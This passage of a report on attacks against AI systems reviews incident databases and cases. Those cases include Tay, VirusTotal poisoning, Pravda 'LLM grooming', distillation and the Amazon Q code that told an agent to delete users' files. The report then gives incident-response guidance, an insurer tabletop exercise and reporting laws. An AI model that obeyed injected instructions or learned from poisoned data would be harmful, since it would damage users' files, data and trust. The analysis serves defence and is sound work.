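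The method partly explains this low share. In-Q-Tel used incidents reported in public media, and journalists are more likely to hear about a self-driving car that crashes than about a malware detector that someone has quietly fooled. The review also stops in 2021, before ChatGPT and before companies let AI agents read their email and run commands. Most publicly reported failures up to then were accidents, but attackers may cause a larger share now.

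### What the public collections count

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review each submission. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the total number of reports as of May. Several reports can describe the same incident, so the number of incidents is much smaller. Stanford's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, according to *The AI Incident Response Playbook* (Sneider, 2026).

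That is a rise of 56% in a year, but people also used AI much more. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* attributes the recent surge in incidents to wider use. McGregor makes a similar point about self-driving cars. They are becoming safer per mile, but total crashes could still increase because the cars are also becoming more common.

These totals are a poor guide to attacks on AI systems because they also include accidents and misuse, such as deepfakes. The boundary between misuse and attack is also unclear. McGregor argues that it is a security incident when someone gets a hosted model to comply with a request it is supposed to refuse. By this rule, a deepfake made by bypassing a commercial image generator's safeguards counts as an attack on AI, but the same deepfake made with an unrestricted open model does not. Changing the rule could greatly change the number of attacks counted, even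 if people's behavior stayed the same.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has a much larger total, about 14,900 as of May 2026, according to *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident*. The total includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, as well as incidents. The monitor relies on public sources, so it misses attacks that companies keep to themselves. Some entries are also wrong about what happened. One listed SearchLeak, a flaw researchers had demonstrated, as having caused harm.

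MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has far fewer cases, but they all concern security. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide for security staff, describes the case studies as "documented incidents". Most of them are demonstrations. CTID's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from MITRE's own research centre, explains that case studies can come from real attacks or from realistic exercises, and MITRE labels each one accordingly. Among the first 17 and the latest 26 case studies in the July 2026 edition, 31 are exercises, including Cylance, Proofpoint and EchoLeak. The other 12 are incidents:

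| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone poisoned training data | Tay; altered files on VirusTotal |
| Someone copied a model through queries | Distillation campaigns against Claude |
| Someone built inputs to fool or misuse a model | Tax fraud using face recognition; a bypass of safeguards on Microsoft's Azure service; malware containing instructions for AI scanners |
| Someone exploited or exposed ordinary software or accounts | PyTorch; Clearview AI; Amazon Q; Postmark |
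| Malware used an AI service as a tool | SesameOp; LAMEHUG |

Only the six cases in the first three rows involve the kinds of attack this report covers, and the malware in the third row did not fool the models that researchers tried it on. A case can also be labeled an "incident" without a reported attack on a model. In the Clearview case, a security researcher found that anyone could register for the company's private code repository. MITRE says an attacker could have used the data there to corrupt the model, but doesn't report that anyone did.

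The growth of ATLAS mostly reflects how much work people put into it. The catalogue had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020 when it accepted research from Trend Micro, a security vendor, in 2025. By July 2026 it had 68. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a single project with 16 companies contributed more than 20 of them.

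Reports from AI companies add cases that these collections would miss, because a provider can see incidents in its traffic that never become news. Microsoft, for example, searched links in email and found companies planting advertising in AI assistants' memories. But each provider sees only its own service and chooses what to publish. None of these reports covers a company that runs an open model on its own servers and keeps few logs.

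### Tay and VirusTotal

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, on 23 March 2016. Users from the message board 4chan sent it racist and abusive messages, Tay began producing similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. MITRE classifies the incident as training data poisoning and says Tay repeated the language unprompted to innocent users, which suggests that Tay had learned it.

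However, users also exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, which required no learning. Microsoft's public apology didn't include a technical comparison of Tay before and after the attack, so outsiders can't tell how many of the offensive messages came from changes to the model. Tay is probably a real case of poisoning, but it was very visible and involved a system that learned from strangers almost immediately.

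The VirusTotal case is closer to the quiet poisoning that security teams worry about. VirusTotal is a service for sharing suspicious files, and security companies use it to improve their detectors. In 2020, according to MITRE, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a program to turn one sample into many variants and uploaded them within a short time. The variants' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. Many wouldn't run, but several security vendors began classifying them as ransomware.

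MITRE says the variants poisoned the data that detectors learn from, but its account doesn't show that a detector changed as a result. An existing detector might have flagged the files because they looked like the original ransomware. To show poisoning, someone would have to compare a detector trained with the variants to one trained without them, and MITRE's entry includes no such comparison and no references. Nobody has identified the uploader or the motive.

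### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because the sites seem to have few human readers, researchers suspect that the network publishes so much in order to influence AI models, which they call "LLM grooming".

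In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as an attack on training data, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web while answering. Those pages don't change the model's weights, and the developer can block the sites.

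*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a second test, in April 2025. Researchers put 13 questions based on false Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeating each question from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the site to support the claim. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

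All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that the main cause is a "data void", a shortage of good sources, and they found little evidence of grooming. This finding is a good reason to doubt that the 33% figure reflects what ordinary users see, but it is a weaker argument against grooming, because a propagandist could choose subjects that nobody else covers. The test also can't show whether training changed the models, since the chatbots could search the web.

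DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined training data directly. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 one year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has around 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They could still make up a large share of the pages on an obscure subject.

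DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article to see whether it could complete the rest, which would suggest that it had seen the text in training. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so DFRLab couldn't test those pages. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

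But a model can't necessarily reproduce a page just because it is in the archive. Common Crawl had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, and the model couldn't reproduce any that DFRLab tried. Common Crawl saved pages from a pro-Chinese network without their text, because the text loaded only when a browser ran the page's code, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do.

DFRLab says that training data "has already been compromised" and cites Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can be enough. But that finding was about planting a backdoor, not making a model treat a false claim as true. A model that can recite an article may still answer questions about it correctly. So far, the evidence shows that Pravda has affected some chatbots' answers through search and that its pages have reached a source of training data, but not that they have changed a model through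 training. Developers can also filter out such pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's domains from its data.

### State media that nobody planted for AI

The best evidence that propaganda can change a model through training comes from text that governments wrote for human readers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions.

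The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. Commercial models can also complete distinctive phrases from state media. In Waight and colleagues' blind test, people judged these models' Chinese answers more favourable to China than their English ones in 75.3% of comparisons.

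The commercial result could have other explanations, such as Chinese writing in general being more positive about China. The experiment with the open model is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what the model learned. They compare the process to data poisoning but believe its influence on AI has so far been unintentional, so this isn't a security incident. A government that wanted to influence models deliberately could do so in the same way, perhaps most easily in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

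### The movement to spoil training data

Some people now poison data openly, as a protest. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement whose members publish misleading or corrupted material, hoping that future models will learn from it and become less useful. Artists have had a similar tool since 2024, when researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, which alters images so that a model trained on them learns the wrong associations.

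Nobody has publicly shown that either effort made a commercial model worse. Degrading a model without a trigger probably takes more poisoned text than planting a backdoor, and a protest movement has to advertise to attract members, so developers can find out where to look. The efforts could still hurt developers without changing a model, since developers have to pay for more filtering and may discard good pages along with the bad.

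### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys could reveal attacks that never become public, but the answers depend on what respondents count as an attack. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Staff at 25 of the 28 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Interviewees named poisoning more often than any other attack when asked which would hurt them most, and the researchers suggested this might be because of Tay's fame.

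Grosse and colleagues later ran two larger surveys. The first, of 139 practitioners, found that some had experienced attacks on machine-learning systems in use. In the second, they asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions in security research. They concluded that the attacks researchers study could all apply in practice, but that researchers often assume an attacker knows more about the system than a real attacker would.

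By 2025, the figures were much higher. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, a survey by the analyst firm Gartner, and one by IO, a company that sells compliance software, asked about attacks in different ways:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | 13% had a breach of an AI model or application; another 8% didn't know |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders | 32% had an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the past year |
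| IO | About 3,000 security managers in the UK and US | 26% had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year |

IO's result would mean that nearly 800 organisations in one sample had experienced poisoning, compared with two poisoning incidents among the 43 ATLAS cases above. Some companies surely keep attacks secret, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most companies don't train their own models, and poisoning is hard to confirm even for those that do. Many respondents may have been thinking of bad data, or of a misleading document that a chatbot had read. The survey is better evidence that security managers worry about poisoning than that a quarter of companies have experienced it.

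IBM's figure is easier to interpret, but it comes only from organisations that had already been breached, so it probably overstates the rate among all companies. Of those with an AI breach, 97% said they lacked proper controls on who could access their AI systems, which suggests ordinary security failures more than sophisticated attacks on models.

Security practitioners were still saying in 2026 that organisations were poorly prepared. Brennen writes that few are ready to respond to AI failures. In a presentation published by NIST, Amazon Web Services (2026) says that customers improvise when they try to contain an incident and can do more damage than the attacker, for example by rolling back a model that other services depend on. Both are impressions from people who advise companies, and neither gives a rate.

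### Are these attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

One of the two main explanations for the thin public record of poisoning and evasion is that attackers don't bother, because easier methods work. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) describes phishing sites that got past a machine-learning detector with simple tricks, such as altering a company's logo, instead of the mathematical methods that researchers study.

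Several of MITRE's incidents support this view, including two in which the attacker did not have to poison a model. In July 2025, someone used a poorly restricted access token to add code to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. The code contained instructions for an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed it for several days, but an error stopped it from running. In the Postmark case, someone published a tool that let AI agents send email, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, then added a line of code that secretly copied every message to the attacker.

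MITRE's ratings of how far each technique has progressed show a similar pattern. It lists hiding malware in a model file as "Realized", meaning attackers have used it, but poisoning a model's weights only as "Demonstrated". An attacker who can get a victim to download a model file can often take over the computer directly, without training a backdoor and hoping it survives. MITRE also lists training data poisoning as "Realized", but a technique can get that rating from very few cases. The poisoning incidents described here are Tay and VirusTotal.

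The other explanation is that successful attacks go unnoticed, as the face-recognition fraud in Shanghai did for nearly two years. Victims who do notice may not report them. McGregor points out that product liability makes companies reluctant to share records of accidents. A company whose poisoned model harmed customers would also worry about liability, even though an attacker was involved.

The two explanations may each be right about different attacks. Simple evasion is probably very common. A spammer who misspells a word to get past a filter has built an adversarial input, but nobody files an incident report because filter companies expect this every day. Backdoors planted through training data are probably much rarer, since they take more effort and an attacker may wait months for a model that turns out not to use the data. But they would also be the hardest attacks to detect, so the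 lack of known cases is weak evidence that they aren't happening.

Companies could find out more by measuring how many attacks they miss. Suppose a company's testers secretly carry out 50 attacks on its AI systems in a year and the security team catches five. If the team also finds three real attacks, the true number may be around 30. If it had caught 45 of the 50, three real attacks would suggest a total of three or four. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few cases, and real attackers may be harder to catch than testers, but they would still help show which explanation is closer to the truth.

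To look for backdoors, researchers could scan the most downloaded models. If they scanned 10,000 with Microsoft's tool, which found 88% of the fixed-reply backdoors in its tests, and confirmed none, then probably fewer than about 1 in 3,000 of those models would have a backdoor of that kind. The result wouldn't cover subtler backdoors or closed models. To study propaganda, DFRLab could repeat its test on a large open model with more recent training data. A developer could also train two small models, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and compare their answers.

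Model extraction is better documented than poisoning or evasion, mainly because the victim holds the evidence. A distillation campaign requires thousands or millions of queries, which the provider can search for in its logs long afterwards. Evidence of poisoning may be in a dataset that the victim never kept. Providers also have more reason to publish extraction cases, because announcing that a competitor copied a model is less embarrassing than admitting that the model harmed customers, and it can help the provider win government support. The longer record of extraction therefore does not prove that it is more common than poisoning or evasion.

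## How should an organisation prepare, rehearse and report?

Much of the evidence and many of the repairs that responders need are available only if someone arranged for them before the incident. The most detailed published advice on this is in CoSAI's framework and OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). The JCDC playbook, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in January 2025, mainly explains how companies can share information about AI incidents with the government and each other. In-Q-Tel published a guidebook in 2024, and NIST began planning guidance in 2026.

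| Guidance | Poisoning | Extraction | Silent failure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Sample playbook for detecting it | Named as an incident type and a subject for drills | Sample playbook for prompt injection; log fields that help detect drift | No extraction playbook |
| OWASP | Warning signs, tests and repairs, including for suppliers' models | Warning signs and limits on queries | Prompt injection, altered inputs and drift | Little on extraction |
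| JCDC | Covered by a general definition | Covered by a general definition | Covered if an attacker caused it | Few steps for a team's own response |
| In-Q-Tel | Policy topics that suit any AI failure | The same topics | The same topics | The topics aren't specific to an attack |
| NIST's 2026 work | Within its planned scope | Within its planned scope | Within its planned scope | Only plans as of May 2026 |

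Model extraction gets the least attention, so a company that sells access to a model will have to write most of its own playbook. Raunak and Cihon describe two NIST projects, one to update incident response for attacks on AI and another to address misuse and malfunction, but they were still asking workshop participants whether existing guidance was sufficient.

The framework's poisoning playbook stops after detection, although *Defending AI Systems*, CoSAI's post promoting the framework, says each playbook covers detection, triage, containment and recovery, which makes them "immediately usable". The prompt-injection playbook goes further, and its response depends on where the injected instruction came from. For example, it suspends the user's session if the user typed the instruction, and disables the agent if the instruction was in the agent's configuration. But this playbook uses a step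 type, "decision", that isn't in the framework's list of types for this format. Security software that follows the format strictly would probably reject the playbook, so a team should treat it as a draft.

OWASP's example targets for the most serious incidents are to contain the harm within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore service within eight. Fifteen minutes is realistic for switching off an agent's tools, but four hours is far too short if the team has to find poisoned data and retrain a large model. Brennen, presenting In-Q-Tel's guidebook, says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. In-Q-Tel therefore wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before it goes live, setting out what to do with the system while the team investigates.

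There is little public evidence that any of this guidance works in a real attack. The JCDC playbook drew on two exercises in 2024 that involved about 150 people from government and industry. Four of CoSAI's five case studies cover attacks that researchers demonstrated. The fifth is the 2019 Capital One breach, a real theft of customer data that did not involve AI.

### What has to exist beforehand

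An organisation first needs an inventory of its models and datasets. For each model version, the inventory should list the training files, their suppliers, the products that use the model, the tools it can call and the fallback if it goes offline. OWASP calls a list of a system's components an AI bill of materials. The organisation can test the inventory by picking a data supplier at random and timing how long it takes to name every model trained on that supplier's files, because a poisoned model may stay in service during that search.

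The organisation also needs saved checkpoints, with hashes, and should practise restoring one, because an old model may no longer run if the surrounding software has changed. At least two people should have written authority to withdraw each important model, and one of them should always be reachable. They need the technical access to do it, because a manager who can authorise a shutdown at 2 a.m. but can't reach an engineer will lose hours.

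For a company with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a team of five to seven people, most of whom also have other jobs. A company that small may have no machine-learning engineer, so it should arrange outside help in advance.

Supplier contracts should specify how quickly the supplier must report tampering, which records it will preserve and how the customer can get them. The customer also needs notice of model changes, because an unannounced update can ruin a comparison between outputs from before and after an attack. After a supplier's incident, OWASP recommends asking the supplier for a written statement of what it fixed and what risk remains. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms' technology contracts to include assistance during incidents, at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. Most small customers can't negotiate special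 terms with a large AI provider, so they should rely more on their own records.

### Developers, fine-tuners and API customers

CoSAI divides responsibility between providers, who secure the model and the servers it runs on, and consumers, who control prompts, filter outputs and watch for incidents in their own applications. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model does some of both.

| | Model developer | Company that fine-tunes | Company that only buys API access |
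|---|---|---|---|
| Must keep | Training data, checkpoints, query and account records | Its own training files, the exact base model and all its fine-tuned versions | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and the model version reported |
| Can repair | The weights | The weights, but not the base model's original training | Its prompts, filters, permissions and choice of provider |
| Needs from others | Records from data suppliers and resellers | The developer's account of how it built the base model | The provider's logs and findings |
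| Must tell | Customers whose products use the model | Its customers, and the developer if the base model seems faulty | Its users, and the provider |

An API customer can still run test questions daily and compare the answers with a second provider's. If the customer learns that its provider's model was compromised, OWASP advises replacing its access keys, limiting its use of the service and rechecking the outputs it received during that period. Rechecking is easy to forget, but if the compromised model sorted job applications for three weeks, switching to another model won't correct any wrongful rejections.

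### Detailed logs and privacy

A prompt may contain a customer's medical history, a password or an unpublished contract. Keeping every prompt for years would attract thieves and could break European rules that limit how much personal data a company keeps and for how long. But if the company deletes prompts too soon, investigators will have no prompts to examine.

A company can base the retention period on how long an attack is likely to go unnoticed. If customers usually dispute payments within 60 days and an investigation takes a month to start, 90 days is a sensible minimum for keeping the payment model's full inputs. The company could keep less revealing records, such as times, accounts, model versions and tool calls, for much longer. It could also keep the full text of every conversation in which an agent moved money, but of only a random sample of conversations about opening hours.

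Access controls can reduce the remaining risk. For example, the company could encrypt the text and require two people to approve each search. When an incident starts, someone must suspend automatic deletion for the affected records, and later restart it. CoSAI advises companies to set retention goals when designing the system, because storage is also limited, and to track which user inputs later become training data. Otherwise a company might delete a malicious conversation from its logs without realising that its next model had been trained on it.

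### A rehearsal in three rounds

CoSAI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, and In-Q-Tel runs one-hour role-play sessions. The following exercise is for a fictional motor and home insurer in Ireland. A claims model approves or rejects about 600 small claims a day, partly using repair costs from a data supplier. A separate pricing model gives brokers instant quotes through an API.

The players should include the claims director, an engineer, a security analyst, a lawyer and someone who handles the press. A facilitator gives them facts a few at a time. A note-taker records when they learn each fact and make each decision, because legal deadlines can start at those moments.

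#### Round one: the data supplier calls

On Monday morning, the supplier says an intruder altered some of its repair records between 3 and 21 March. The insurer trained version 9 of its claims model, which is now in use, in April. The facilitator doesn't say whether version 9 used the altered records, so the players have to find out from the inventory.

They must then decide whether to withdraw version 9 before anyone knows if the tampering changed its behaviour. Staff can handle 400 claims a day by hand, so relying on them alone would add 200 claims a day to the backlog. Version 8, trained in October, could take the simplest claims. The players have to weigh the risk of keeping version 9 against the delay and extra cost of withdrawing it.

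A helpful engineer may overwrite the altered files with corrected ones from the supplier, which would destroy the best evidence of what the intruder wanted. The team should save the files as delivered, the supplier's messages, version 9's weights and training list, and every decision version 9 made. It can then put version 8 into service and train version 10 without the supplier's March files.

#### Round two: the broker that never sells

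Two weeks later, an analyst notices that a new broker account requested 90,000 quotes over four nights and sold no policies. Each request changed one detail of an imaginary driver, such as age or postcode. A price-comparison website sends the insurer 400,000 requests a day, but these resemble those of real drivers and lead to sales.

In-Q-Tel's list of policy topics includes "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching an attacker and stopping them. If the players watch for another day, they might find linked accounts, but at the current rate the attacker would also collect more than 20,000 quotes. The players could instead limit the account to a few hundred quotes a day while they look for others that share its payment card or address.

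If the players respond with one low limit for every broker, the comparison website will reach it first, and the insurer will lose real customers. The players may also close the account before saving its records, or leave the decision to a sales manager who sees a promising new broker. The insurer should keep the queries, quotes, registration papers, payment details and the version of the pricing model. It should also work out how a rival could use the quotes, for example by undercutting it on its most profitable drivers.

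#### Round three: sixty bumpers

Six months later, a fraud investigator finds 60 false claims for bumper repairs, which version 10 approved over five weeks. They averaged €1,900 and came from three garages, and every invoice contains the same odd phrase about paint. The dashboard shows 96% accuracy, unchanged from the month before, because 60 mistakes among about 21,000 decisions are too few to affect the figure noticeably.

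The players need to decide which claims to stop approving automatically. If they block only the three garages, the fraudsters could switch to a fourth, but stopping all automatic approvals would bring back the backlog. Sending every bumper claim to staff is a reasonable first step, since the players don't yet know whether the garages, the phrase or something else caused the model's errors.

The players could easily make the mistake of treating this as ordinary insurance fraud. The fraud department would then pursue the garages and perhaps recover some money, but nobody would ask why the model approved the claims. The players should save the original invoices and photographs, the model's scores, the payment records and similar claims that the model rejected. If they use a language model to summarise the invoices, they should run it in isolation, because an invoice could contain instructions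 for it. CoSAI warns that AI tools for forensic work can be targets too.

The team can now search the altered files from round one for the phrase, provided it didn't overwrite them during that round. If the phrase is there, the supplier probably had the dates wrong, and some of the tampered data got into version 10. If it isn't, the fraudsters more likely found a weakness in the model themselves.

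### What the law requires companies to report

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | Effectively postponed |
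| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model's developer | A serious incident | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report within a month | In force through national laws |
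| DORA | Banks, insurers and other EU financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | In force since January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
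| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar events | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Covered infrastructure organisations | A qualifying cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | Awaiting approval |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement doesn't include the article on reporting, but it does cover the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably doesn't apply to any systems yet. Even after 2027, the duty may not cover the Irish insurer's models, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for motor or home insurance.

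*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the US CIRCIA rule had been under White House review since 1 October. For now, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA, though other organisations may do so voluntarily. On CISA's new form, organisations indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. None of these categories clearly covers a customer who copies a model by asking it questions.

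### Events that may trigger no duty

CoSAI says that attacks on a model's confidentiality, integrity or availability are breaches for regulatory purposes. That is a cautious rule for deciding when to call a lawyer, but most of the relevant laws also require a certain kind or amount of harm.

| Event | Likely duty |
|---|---|
| A developer finds poisoned documents before training on them | None |
| A competitor distils a model through fraudulent accounts | Often none |
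| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, but nobody is hurt | A report to the EU's AI Office, if the model has systemic risk; none under SB 53 |
| An injected instruction makes an assistant leak customers' personal data | A report under EU data-protection law, usually within 72 hours |
| Researchers show that such a leak is possible, but nobody exploits it | Usually none |
| An altered input makes a diagnostic system miss a tumour, and the patient dies | A report under the EU AI Act once its high-risk rules apply; perhaps one under medical-device law already |

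Distillation is the clearest gap in the reporting rules, because it injures nobody directly and the provider's service keeps working. The EU code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers who sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, but a distiller takes the model's answers rather than its weights. NIS2 might apply to some providers, because an EU regulation for cloud services and certain other digital businesses treats an incident as significant if it could expose trade secrets. It is unsettled whether millions of answers amount to a trade secret, so a campaign of the size Anthropic described in February might create no duty to report.

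In round three of the rehearsal, a small difference in the number of false claims found can affect whether the incident is major under DORA. An incident that affects a critical service is usually major if it passes two of several thresholds, which include a duration of more than 24 hours and a cost above €100,000. The false claims ran for five weeks and cost 60 × €1,900 = €114,000, so they pass both. If the investigator had found only 50 false claims, they would have cost €95,000, but fees for outside investigators and overtime also count and could bring the total above €100,000.

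The insurer also has to decide whether this was a technology incident. If tampered training data caused the approvals, someone compromised the system's integrity. If the fraudsters only sent misleading invoices through the normal claims form, a lawyer could argue that it was ordinary fraud. The team probably won't know which of these happened within 24 hours. DORA lets a firm reclassify an incident later, so notifying early and stating what is uncertain is usually safer than waiting for the diagnosis.

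Similar questions arise in the first two rounds. Withdrawing version 9 could itself last for days and cost more than €100,000 in extra staff, which might push the first incident over DORA's thresholds. The second incident, the copied quotes, probably wouldn't reach them, since the pricing service kept working and revealed no customers' data.

### Sharing what the law doesn't require

Voluntary sharing matters more where the law requires no report. MITRE has run an AI incident-sharing programme since 2024. Organisations submit incidents, and the programme circulates anonymised versions among participants. MITRE also accepts case studies for publication in its ATLAS catalogue. The Irish insurer could report the bumper claims without naming itself, and another insurer might recognise the method.

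The members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large AI developers, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. This is useful for reporting distillation campaigns that target several providers. A small company that fine-tunes an open model can't use that channel, so it has to report through MITRE, a government agency or its industry's own sharing group.

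A useful report on poisoning contains something others can search for, such as the hash of a poisoned file or the web address that served it. CoSAI recommends writing reports in a standard format called STIX, which security software can read automatically, and says companies should remove personal data before sharing them. It acknowledges that the work of anonymising data discourages many from sharing. The exact wording of a successful injection can help copycats, so a company may want to share it only with a trusted group until others have fixed the weakness.

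A 2015 law protects American companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. In *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that a temporary extension keeps those protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035. If the protections lapse, a company's lawyers may advise it to share less, even about an attack that its competitors are likely to face next.
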